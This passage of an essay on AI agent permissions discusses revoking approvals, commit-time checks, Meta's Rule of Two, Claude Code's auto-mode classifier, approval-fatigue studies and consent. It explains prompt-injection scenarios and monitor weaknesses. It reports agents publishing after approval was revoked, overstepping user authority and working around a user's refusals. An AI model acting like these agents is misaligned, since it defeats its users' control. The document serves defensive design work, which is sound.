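5. Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that the request came from.

All the parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose Ana approves the first draft of a contract. The draft changes, she approves the second version, and then she withdraws that second approval. A careless program might find that one approval is live (for the first draft) and that one approval matches the current text (for the second draft), and send the contract. Neither approval permits that. In symbols, with $J$ for an approval and $s$ for a condition, the system needs

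$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ J \text{ satisfies } s \qquad \text{and not merely} \qquad \forall s\ \exists J:\ J \text{ satisfies } s$$

"Always allow" can still work under this scheme. The software that holds the permission has to derive its approval of each exact act from a saved scope that covers everything in the request. A rule that covers only the first part of a command wouldn't be enough. If Ana's software had saved the notes folder and her team's addresses, it could approve each set of notes without asking her.

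The arrangement is weaker when one service handles the approval and another controls what it protects, such as when one company runs the assistant and another runs the mailbox. The approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact act, and the other service uses it up when it performs the act. If Ana withdraws her permission after the reservation is issued but before it is used, the reservation still works until it expires, which took between a hundredth of a second and ten seconds in the tests.

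### Approvals that failed in real products

Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories (public notices about flaws) that met fixed criteria. All described faults in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code that the vendors had since fixed. In each case, the user or operator had approved something and the agent did something else.

In five cases, an approval stayed valid after something changed. In one, a user approved running a script, someone rewrote it, and the new version ran under the old approval. In another, an approved action waited in a queue while the operator tightened the policy, and it still ran. In the other 12 cases, nothing changed after the approval, but the approval had never covered what the product did. One product hid some of a command's arguments when it showed the command to the user, and another accepted approval for a file transfer and then performed it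 on a different machine.

In 12 of the 17 failures, the agent exceeded the scope of a permission that was still valid, so a system that looked only for changed circumstances would have missed them. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and the selection rules excluded several other kinds of fault, so the proportions may not hold for agents in general.

### What agents did when approval disappeared

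Santos-Grueiro also tested what happens when an owner withdraws approval during a job. In one experiment, agents built with the OpenHands toolkit fixed bugs in a software library, tested the result and published it. After an agent had read its approval to publish, the release service silently revoked that approval. The service then either checked the approval again at publication or checked only that the code it was replacing hadn't changed.

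GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made four attempts under each arrangement. All 12 revoked publications went through without the second check, and none did with it. With the check in place, the service still accepted all 12 publications in the runs where nobody had revoked anything. The two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

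Predictably, a service that checks approvals blocks unapproved acts, and one that doesn't check them allows those acts. The more informative finding is that the unauthorized publications all contained working code that passed its tests, so a company that judged its agents by finished work would have counted them as successes.

The designer could instead tell the agent that its permission has changed. In a different experiment, an owner changed something in 36 runs per model. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 runs when it got no signal and in one when it got a notice. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the number fell from 30 to zero. The smaller models improved less, with Gemma 4 31B falling from 34 to 10 and Qwen2.5-7B from 26 to 15. Letting agents look up the status themselves worked well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always did so, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12 runs and still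 went ahead without authority in 22.

A notice is therefore worth sending, but it can arrive after the agent has made its request. Also, no attacker told these agents to ignore the notice, but one might tell Ana's assistant to do so.

CommitGate, the program that selects a complete justification, took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler program that made the same checks. That difference doesn't show the full time spent checking, but the whole operation took only 47 to 57 milliseconds, which nobody sending an email would notice.

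### Authority that ends with the subtask

An agent may need a particular power for only a few minutes of a long job. In *Lingering Authority* (2026), Santos-Grueiro describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents that withdraws such a power when the part of the job that needed it is over. In the main example, an agent has to add a time limit to one file and carry the change into another:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
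2. It asks for the second file. The task's written rules list that file as available on request, so PORTICO issues a temporary handle, a reference that the agent must present to use the file.
3. The agent edits the second file, and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO treats the passed tests as the end of the subtask. It removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and rejects any later attempt to use it.

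The agent can't get an unrelated file of notes at any stage, because the rules don't mention that file. Its request can only select an existing rule. The agent also can't reopen a finished subtask by writing that it needs a file again. Reopening it requires an event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval.

The experiments compared PORTICO with a version that gave the agent the same powers at the same times but never took them back. Agents did equally well on the tasks with both versions. When agents tried to reuse a power after the subtask had ended, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. The numbers are small, and the blocked attempts follow directly from the design, but the equal success suggests that powers can be taken back with little loss of performance in well-defined coding work.

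For Ana's assistant, the subtask would be sending notes after a meeting. The assistant would gain access to the email tool when a meeting ended and lose it once the notes were sent. If it read the supplier's message at any other time, it could not send the contract. It could still send the contract if it read the message while preparing the notes, so the permission would also have to limit recipients and attachments.

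The rule also needs a trustworthy trigger. A calendar entry is unsuitable because strangers can send Ana meeting invitations. If each invitation let the assistant send email, an attacker could enable that permission by inviting her to a meeting.

Taking a permission back becomes more complicated when agents pass permissions to one another. Suppose Ana's assistant lets a helper agent send the notes, and the office manager may have authorized the helper separately. If Ana withdraws her permission, the helper has to stop in one case and may carry on in the other, although before the withdrawal the list of who could send notes was identical in both. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove that with $N$ agents, software may have to remember at least

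$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

yes-or-no facts about past grants that the present pattern of access doesn't reveal. For ten agents that is only 45 facts, which any computer can store, but a system that saves only the current permissions has already lost them.

Four language models got at most 2 of 16 pairs of cases right when they had to work out the answer from a short extract of the history. They got 15 or 16 right when trusted software supplied the decision, which suggests leaving the bookkeeping to software.

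### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a much simpler way to decide what an agent should lose. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

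A serious attack usually requires an agent that can take in outside content, such as a hostile email, reach something valuable, and then send it out or act on it. An agent that needs all three abilities should start a new session with an empty working memory or work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

Once Ana's assistant has read the supplier's message, it has A, and its access to her mailbox gives it B. In Meta's example, an email agent with both may send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Under that rule, the assistant could send Ana's notes to her team, but the contract and the invoice reply would wait until a person had checked them. The result is the same as in the last column of the table, but this approach doesn't require a list of changes.

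An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. Meta describes an agent that first browses the internet without private data, then gains access to internal systems but permanently loses its ability to communicate. The order matters because anything hostile the agent read while browsing is still in its working memory when it reaches the private data.

The rule is easy to apply but coarse. It treats a shopping list and a medical record alike if both count as private, and Meta acknowledges that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An assistant that reads only trusted mail could still send the wrong contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that keeping the three apart may suit higher-risk uses, but that companies should weigh the security against the loss of usefulness.

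### Claude Code and Muse

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to review the agent's actions and suspends the user's broadest allow-rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these include rules for running programs through package managers, and that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A rule missing from Anthropic's list could therefore still let a dangerous command bypass the classifier.

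The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content returned by its tools. A hostile web page therefore can't influence it directly, and a misled agent's explanations can't sway it. But the classifier can still misjudge consent. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by something the user had said. In one type of failure, the user had approved a similar action once before, and the classifier applied that approval to the new action.

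Auto mode also reduces the agent's authority in response to its behaviour. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a sensible use of evidence in Zhang and Zhang's terms, because repeated blocks can only reduce what the agent may do without asking.

The return of the broad rules is less reassuring, because they come back when the user leaves auto mode, whatever the agent has read by then. An agent that read a hostile page ten minutes earlier may then be able to run any Python program without a prompt or a check by the classifier. Restoring the rules only when a new session starts would deal with this, since the page would no longer be in the agent's working memory.

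A separate agent called Sentinel controls what Muse, Meta's personal assistant, can do. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Sentinel runs on the same virtual computer as Muse but is kept apart from it at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user, and that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

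With such a system, Ana could let Muse send this week's notes without giving it permanent access to her whole mailbox. A separate component also fits Zhang and Zhang's requirement that the agent can't alter its monitor. The technology news site SiliconANGLE quotes a Meta engineer saying that Muse can't override Sentinel. But separation doesn't guarantee good decisions. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports that tests before the launch found prompt injections that sometimes got past Muse's guardrails.

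### Letting authority recover

Most of these systems define how to reduce an agent's authority more clearly than how to restore it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a newer design that handles both in one process. The user or company sets a limit on the agent's authority, which rises and falls within that limit depending on the evidence that currently supports it.

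Shajari distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies now. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the test results are still valid, but they no longer show that the agent can trade safely. The system might then lower the agent's limits or require a person to approve each order. It can expand the agent's authority again when markets calm down or the agent passes a test in rougher conditions.

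A test might have shown that Ana's assistant resists instructions hidden in ordinary text. That result wouldn't apply if the supplier sent a scanned image, so the assistant could lose permission to send attachments while it processed the image.

The system gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. In Shajari's example, an agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order joins a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software rejects it and requires a new approval. This applies the idea behind commit-time authorization to the agent's whole level of authority. Shajari has tested the design only in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker, so its value for email or medical work is unknown.

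### Losing work that the user had authorized

People give agents standing permissions so that work can continue without them, and each reduction in those permissions limits what the agent can do unattended. The Frontier Model Forum lists "adaptive least privilege", which grants a permission only for a specific task and revokes it when the task ends, as an open research question. It notes that people value agents largely for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. If Ana had to restore the permission each morning, the agent would save her little or no work.

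Some losses come from tying an approval to too many facts. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval to change a customer-service ticket depended on the ticket's entire version. When someone altered a field that the agent hadn't read, the system refused a change that was still reasonable. In another set of tests, tying each approval only to the facts that mattered to the act prevented such refusals. Similarly, Ana's permission to send the notes should depend on the notes and the recipients, not on unrelated facts such as the supplier's logo.

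A fallback can save much of the remaining work. In the OpenHands test, after the release service refused to publish the agents' code, the agents put it on a separate testing site in 11 of 12 runs. Their instructions allowed this, and the site had its own live approval. For an email assistant, the natural fallback is to save a draft. When Ana comes back from lunch, the reply about the invoice is ready and she only has to check the address.

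Agents don't always find a permitted way forward by themselves. In 42 runs where one existed, GPT-5.6 Sol found it 30 times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found it 16 times. The OpenHands agents probably did better because someone had told them what to do. A draft also won't help if Ana is asleep and the supplier needs an answer by midnight, so some authorized work still won't get done.

### Changes that nobody listed

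Designers can't think of everything that might make an old permission unsafe, and the effect of forgetting something depends on what they list. Zhang and Zhang list the changes after which a permission still holds, so when the monitor detects a kind of change that isn't listed, it stops the agent and interrupts the user. Anthropic lists the rules that are too broad to keep, so a broad rule missing from the list stays active and may expose the user to harm.

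This makes the list of survivable changes the better choice for serious acts, but it is much stricter than the law on advance decisions, which disregards changes that wouldn't have affected the patient's choice. Under a strict list, even a harmless change would suspend Ana's permission if nobody had included it. At the extreme, software could cancel a permission whenever it detected any change in the agent's state, so the arrival of a single email would be enough.

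The list also doesn't help when the monitor can't detect a change. If the company behind a tool altered how it worked without telling anyone, no label would appear. Commit-time authorization has a similar gap because it checks only the facts specified in its policy. If the policy doesn't cover where an address came from, a current approval for "the supplier's address" might let the contract go to the false one.

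The labels on untrusted content fill part of this gap, because they don't require the designer to foresee what a message will say. A designer could make an approval hold only if untrusted content hadn't determined the address. The designer would still have to foresee that the origin of an address matters.

### Harm within the narrower limits

Reducing authority doesn't make it less likely that a message will mislead the assistant. It limits what the assistant can do afterwards. If the permission allows at most $k$ more acts, and $H(a)$ is the harm that the act $a$ could do, then a rough upper limit on the damage is

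$$k \times \max_{a \in P_t} H(a)$$

This limit holds only if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action. Reading a confidential file and sending an ordinary email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file.

The formula also shows why removing only the acts that look most dangerous isn't enough. Holding the contract protects Ana from one kind of loss. But if the notes still go out with a false account number, a colleague may pay the next invoice to a thief. That loss could be as large as if the contract had gone astray, and her colleagues might be less suspicious of the number because it came from Ana.

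To prevent this, the narrower permission has to cover what goes into the notes as well as where they go. The assistant could send notes that contain only what Ana and her team wrote, and hold any that draw on the supplier's message until Ana has seen them. On most Thursdays, the notes would contain nothing from outsiders and would go out as usual.

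## Asking the person again

When one of these systems holds back an email, Ana usually gets a question. Her answer should be more informative than Monday's permission, because she gives it on Thursday, about one particular email, with the facts in front of her. But she gave Monday's permission because she was tired of confirming things. If she says yes on Thursday for the same reason, her answer is little more informative than that permission was.

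### How often people catch a dangerous request

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled study of how people answer permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

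The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

Some of this is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people have to approve many things. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They missed most of them even early on, so asking less often wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

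Anthropic was explaining why it had made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own files and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. A classifier that blocked everything would also have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for these sessions.

Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

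### Why players of a game did better

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports much better results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7 percent of blatantly destructive commands, which are probably the closest match to those in Anthropic's study.

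The players knew that they were looking for threats, and about 34 percent of the commands they saw were threats. The testers had a coding job to finish and saw one dangerous command in a whole session. A sensible person needs much stronger grounds for suspicion in the second situation. If a command looks $L$ times as likely to come from an attack as from ordinary work, and a share $\pi$ of all commands are attacks, then

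$$\text{odds that it is an attack} = L \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In the game, $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is about 0.52. With one threat in 50 prompts, it is about 0.02, so the same suspicious appearance implies odds of a threat about 25 times lower. Few people calculate this, but they do learn how often to expect a threat.

The game suggests that many people can recognize a dangerous command when they are looking for one, and the tester study suggests that they mostly aren't looking while they work. Ana's situation on Thursday is closer to the tester study, since real attacks are probably rarer than one per session. But her own contract is at stake, which might make her more careful than a paid tester.

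High alertness also led players to block safe commands in the game. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45 percent of the time. Only 20.8 percent of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### What a new yes is worth

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of these prompts are presumably harmless, so a high rate isn't alarming in itself. What matters is how much less often people say yes to a dangerous act. Let $D$ mean that an act is dangerous and $Y$ that the user approves it. Then

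$$\frac{P(D \mid Y)}{P(\neg D \mid Y)} = \frac{P(Y \mid D)}{P(Y \mid \neg D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)}$$

The testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands. If people approve about 97 percent of harmless ones, the first fraction on the right is 0.89, so a yes reduces the odds of danger by only 11 percent. After 50 prompts, the reduction is about 2 percent. This estimate is rough because the two approval rates come from different settings, but a yes of this kind is very weak evidence that anyone checked.

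People may not realize how little they check permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests looked alike.

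Code review shows a similar trend over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and their comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Their approval of human-written code fell in the same period, so they weren't simply becoming more lenient.

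The agents may have earned some of this trust by improving. Yu and colleagues think habituation is a better explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to comment less. But this pattern could also reflect improvement, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on.

The closest evidence to Ana's situation comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The participants it asked about every action approved 40 percent of these extra ones.

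Another group first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67 percent of the extras they were asked about under those rules. Both groups felt in control. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the second group decided only about actions that their own rules had left open.

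Some of these approvals may have been valid consent. In the group that approved every action separately, 88 percent agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had assigned that call, but a traveller might well want it, and asking her is partly meant to let her add to the task. Approvals of extras that participants had earlier said the assistant should never do are harder to defend as consent. When an "ask" rule later returned 56 of these extras to them, they approved 24. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have stopped checking.

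### When to ask

Asking people for approval too often can lead them to turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

People engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous step, because most rejections probably mean that the user wanted the work done differently.

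According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, carries the least information. Some systems instead ask the user to approve a whole plan, which gives them more to judge.

Ana could approve a plan on Thursday morning to send the notes, draft replies to suppliers and leave contracts alone. As with CaMeL, the plan should be complete before the assistant reads any mail. But a plan made that early can't include an address that arrives at noon, so the assistant also needs to tell her about changes as they come up.

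*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared asking users questions during a task with asking for a single confirmation at the end, using simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred being asked during the task. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and a question at the end can't stop an email that has already been sent.

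### Confirming consent before surgery

Surgeons have a long-standing version of this problem. A patient may agree to an operation weeks before it happens, and surgical consent usually runs in stages, from the first discussion to a final confirmation before the procedure, as *Is Consent-GPT valid?* describes. The GMC tells doctors to review the patient's decision immediately before treatment, and says that this is particularly important if:

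- a colleague had the original discussion with the patient;
- significant time has passed;
- the patient's condition has changed;
- the doctor has reason to think the patient has changed her mind;
- any part of the treatment has changed;
- new information about benefits or risks might lead her to choose differently.

Most of this list would apply to an assistant. The first item resembles a case where a helper agent relies on a permission Ana gave to another agent, and the last resembles one where an assistant has just read a stranger's message. The GMC also says that obtaining consent needn't always be formal or time-consuming, so a review can be a short conversation.

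A patient waiting for an operation doesn't suffer from approval fatigue, because the conversation is unusual for her and she has every reason to pay attention. With software, the question has become routine for the person answering. Applying the GMC's rule literally here, with a review before every email, would remove the attention that makes the rule work in a hospital.

The last moment before an act can also be a bad time to decide. *Coerced consent in clinical research* says that researchers often avoid recruiting patients into anaesthesia trials on the day of surgery, because the patients may have too little time to think and may feel unable to refuse. It counters that hospitals still presume these patients can confirm or withdraw consent to the surgery itself, and that nobody has properly tested the worry.

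Confirming an operation is easier than joining a trial, though, because the patient has already thought about the operation. Ana's contract is more like the trial, because on Monday she was thinking about meeting notes. A yes on Thursday would be her first real decision about sending the contract, so "Is this still all right?" would be the wrong question. An attacker can also choose when she is asked, for example by claiming that the contract must arrive within the hour. She should be able to put off answering without losing the draft.

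### A question about the contract

Many current prompts would show Ana the name of the email tool and a button. A better one would say what has changed, who would receive what, and where the request came from:

> Send the signed supply contract outside your company?
>
> It would go to an address you have never written to, taken from a message that arrived at 10:42 today. Nothing in your earlier mail confirms the address. On Monday you allowed the assistant to send email, and since then it has sent only meeting notes to your team. You can't recall this email once it is sent.

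The software should show the full address and let Ana open the attachment. It shouldn't repeat the supplier's reasons for wanting the contract, since that would give an attacker a chance to argue with her. The warning that the email is final follows Salerno and colleagues' recommendation that prompts show whether the user can undo an action.

The software could let Ana send this email once, keep it as a draft, or refuse. It shouldn't offer "Always", because one unusual contract is a poor basis for a general rule. It also shouldn't create such a rule itself after she has approved several contracts. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a settled preference.

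A refusal can be unclear too. One of their interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. He couldn't tell whether the agent was respecting his refusal. If Ana refuses, the software should ask whether she objects to this address or to sending the contract at all. Otherwise the assistant might upload the contract to a file-sharing site and email the link.

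Even if Ana says yes, the address could still be fake, so the prompt should also offer to hold the email until she has phoned the supplier.

### Showing the act itself

Whether that question is accurate depends on who writes it. Many coding agents write the text that the user approves. If the supplier's message has misled Ana's assistant, the assistant might describe the contract as "updated meeting documents", and she would approve a description that doesn't match what it is doing.

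Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing protection "consent integrity". Digital signatures and the devices that hold cryptocurrency have faced the same difficulty, because a person may see one document or payment on screen and authorize another. For agents, Weng sets four requirements:

1. Software outside the agent writes the description, working from the intercepted act and not from the agent's account of it.
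2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data is going and whether anything will be destroyed.
3. The question and the answer travel through a channel that the agent can't alter or answer for the user.
4. The yes applies only to that exact act, so the software refuses anything substituted afterwards.

The fourth requirement serves the same purpose as commit-time authorization. If the software can't determine what an act will do, it should report that to the user instead of presenting the act as safe.

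This is hard to do without bringing the fatigue back. Weng's prototype checked 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs. It flagged 90 percent and let the other 10 percent through, all of them involving programs on its list of trusted tools. The prototype also checked 28,798 examples of normal use and marked 87 percent as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool wasn't on that list. A longer list would mean fewer pointless questions but more missed attacks.

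Email should be easier than commands, because the recipient, text and attachments are separate fields that software can display exactly, whereas a short command may run a long program that the user never sees.

Weng assumes that every act passes through the outside software and that the agent can't reach the channel, which are the hardest parts of the first and third requirements. Weng also didn't test whether people understand an accurate description, and the game gives some reason to doubt that they do. Players approved one familiar command 64.7 percent of the time, although it ran a script that also sent data to an outside server and the log just above the prompt showed the script.

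Software outside the agent should also decide when to ask, because an agent that an attacker controls may skip the question. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained to ask for confirmation before consequential acts. It did so in 91 percent of relevant cases overall, and for about 100 percent of payments and high-stakes messages. But in separate tests with hostile web pages, the same agent resisted attempts to steal data only 67 to 78 percent of the time.

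### Letting software answer for her

If people miss most dangerous requests, a designer might let software answer the requests instead. Claude Code's classifier already does this in auto mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists as the starting mode in recent versions.

Anthropic published error rates for this classifier in March 2026. It blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic says that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards.

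The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check missed only 6.6 percent of the overstepping actions but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. A slower second check clears most of the false alarms but also allows some actions it should have stopped. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misread consent, not unnoticed danger. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent tries to overwrite the project's shared history. The user did ask for a cleanup, but didn't mention overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An independent stress test that Weng cites found that misses rose sharply when the limits of the user's request were ambiguous.

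"Always send email" is ambiguous in this way. The classifier doesn't receive the supplier's message, so it can't determine where the new address came from. It would have Ana's permission and a proposed email to an address she never mentioned. Under Anthropic's instructions, whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so the classifier should block the email. If it applied "always" literally, it would make the same mistake as with the code changes.

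### Whether the software's answer is consent

The classifier can interpret a permission that Ana gave, as a human agent interprets a principal's instructions. When it decides that Monday's "always" covers this week's notes, the consent is still Ana's, and the classifier has only worked out how far it extends.

It can also predict that she would probably agree to send the contract, but she hasn't consented just because it predicts she would. This is true even if the prediction is right, as predictions of users' choices often are. The donors in the Seattle dementia study mostly agreed to share their data and still thought it important that the researchers had asked. If the researchers had correctly guessed the donors' answers instead, they would have built the same database, but the donors would not have made the decision themselves.

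Asking again can also fail to obtain consent if the person is too tired to read the prompt. The testers who approved a dangerous command without reading it gave an answer, but it didn't reflect a decision about that command. If consent requires actual understanding, they probably didn't consent. I think their approval wasn't consent, but that doesn't make a prediction of someone's answer count as consent.

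Products don't always tell users which of the two they are getting. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt, though that explanation may not describe what the software really did. A draft does little harm, but a user who chooses that setting expects to make the decision herself.

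The classifier is safer as a filter than as a substitute for Ana. It could let through emails that her permission already covers and ask her about the ones it would otherwise block, without approving anything new on her behalf. Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's actions oversteps. If the software asked Ana about every action, 999 of every 1,000 questions would be pointless. If it asked only about the actions the classifier flagged, at the March error rates she would get about five questions per 1,000 actions, and roughly one in six would matter. That share is much closer to the share of threats in the game, where people kept looking for threats because they kept finding them.

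Actions that the classifier missed would still go ahead without anyone asking Ana, and a signed contract is too important to risk that. For a few kinds of email, such as a contract going to a new outside address, a fixed rule should require asking Ana regardless of the classifier's output.

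## How far a user's permission should reach

Ana may not want a rule like that. Suppose she has read about prompt injection and understands that a supplier's message could steer her assistant. She still says that the assistant has her permission to send email no matter what it reads, and that it should stop asking her. Nobody has tricked or rushed her into this.

### The case for doing as she asks

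The mailbox is hers and, for the moment, suppose that any loss would be hers too. Interruptions also cost her something. If the software holds $n$ emails a year and each takes $c$ worth of her time, the checks are worth having, from her point of view, only if

$$nc < \Delta p \times L$$

Here $L$ is what a successful attack would cost her, and $\Delta p$ is how much the checks reduce the yearly chance of one. Twenty held emails a week, at half a minute each, take almost nine hours a year, or about $350 if she values her time at $40 an hour. Checks that cut the chance of losing $5,000 from 5 percent to 1 percent would save her an average of $200 a year, so she would be right to turn them off. These figures are invented, but her actual figures could easily lead to the same conclusion.

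The risk depends on the product. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 hidden-instruction attacks on coding agents, ten times each. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be reasonable for Ana to accept the lower risk but reckless to accept the higher one. Even the low figure may understate her assistant's risk, because the attacks were tuned against an older Claude model.

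OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a more general reason to defer to Ana. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them. Similarly, a company that overruled Ana for her own good would be deciding how much risk an adult may take with her own mailbox, and she would lose time as a result.

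### Whether a block overrides her

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished hard paternalism, which protects competent adults from their own voluntary choices, from soft paternalism, which protects them only from choices that aren't really theirs, for example because they acted in ignorance or under pressure. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism and accepted the soft kind.

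Feinberg drew on an example from John Stuart Mill, in which a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and wants to cross anyway, the passer-by should let him. Feinberg also allowed a brief intervention to find out whether a choice was voluntary, and wanted stronger evidence of voluntariness when the harm was more serious or harder to reverse.

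On this view, blocking Thursday's contract seems easy to justify. Ana never chose to send it to a fraudster, so blocking it interferes only with the attacker's choice. Similarly, a woman who leaves her front door unlocked because she is tired of carrying keys hasn't agreed to a burglary. A neighbour who stops a burglar in her hall doesn't override her choice.

But the software can't block only attacks. Ana wants to send the reply about the invoice, and it looks just like a fraud. Because attacks are rare, most of what a classifier blocked would be legitimate too. Blocking it would override users, just as a neighbour who turned away five friends for every burglar would override the homeowner, especially if the homeowner had asked the neighbour to leave the door alone.

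Ana didn't choose the fraud, but she did choose to risk it by running an assistant that a stranger could fool. Similarly, a motorcyclist without a helmet doesn't choose to crash but rides knowing that he might, and forcing him to wear a helmet for his own sake is hard paternalism. Forcing Ana to accept the checks that detect an attack would override her choice, even though stopping the attack would not.

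Feinberg's view still lets the company make sure that she means it. It could ask once, in her account settings, and warn her that the assistant might send a signed contract to a stranger and that she might not find out for weeks. Clicking "always" to get rid of a prompt wouldn't be enough. Once she has given a considered answer, asking again about every email is hard to defend if she could recover from the loss. It is easier to defend if the loss could ruin her, because she is accepting the effects of messages that nobody has written yet, which even a well-informed person can't picture very clearly.

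The company can also protect her without requiring her attention. It could hold each email to a new address in the outbox for ten minutes and notify her. This would slow her down a little, but the email would go out unless she stopped it.

### What developers let users waive

When Ana says that her permission stands whatever the assistant reads, she means that it may keep sending email for her, not that it should do what strangers tell it. If a prompt injection succeeds, the assistant uses that permission to carry out a stranger's instructions. Developers' published rules mostly concern whether an assistant should follow instructions in text from strangers at all.

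OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's "root" rules come first, and no developer or user can override them. Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat an instruction in the supplier's message as information. That default is a root rule. The entry for the August 18, 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to the default.

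The rule does let users lend their authority to a text. They can do this explicitly, by telling the assistant to follow the instructions on a certain page, or implicitly. For example, a programmer who asks for a new feature normally expects the agent to follow the instruction files in her project. When the model finds instructions in a tool's output, OpenAI wants it to:

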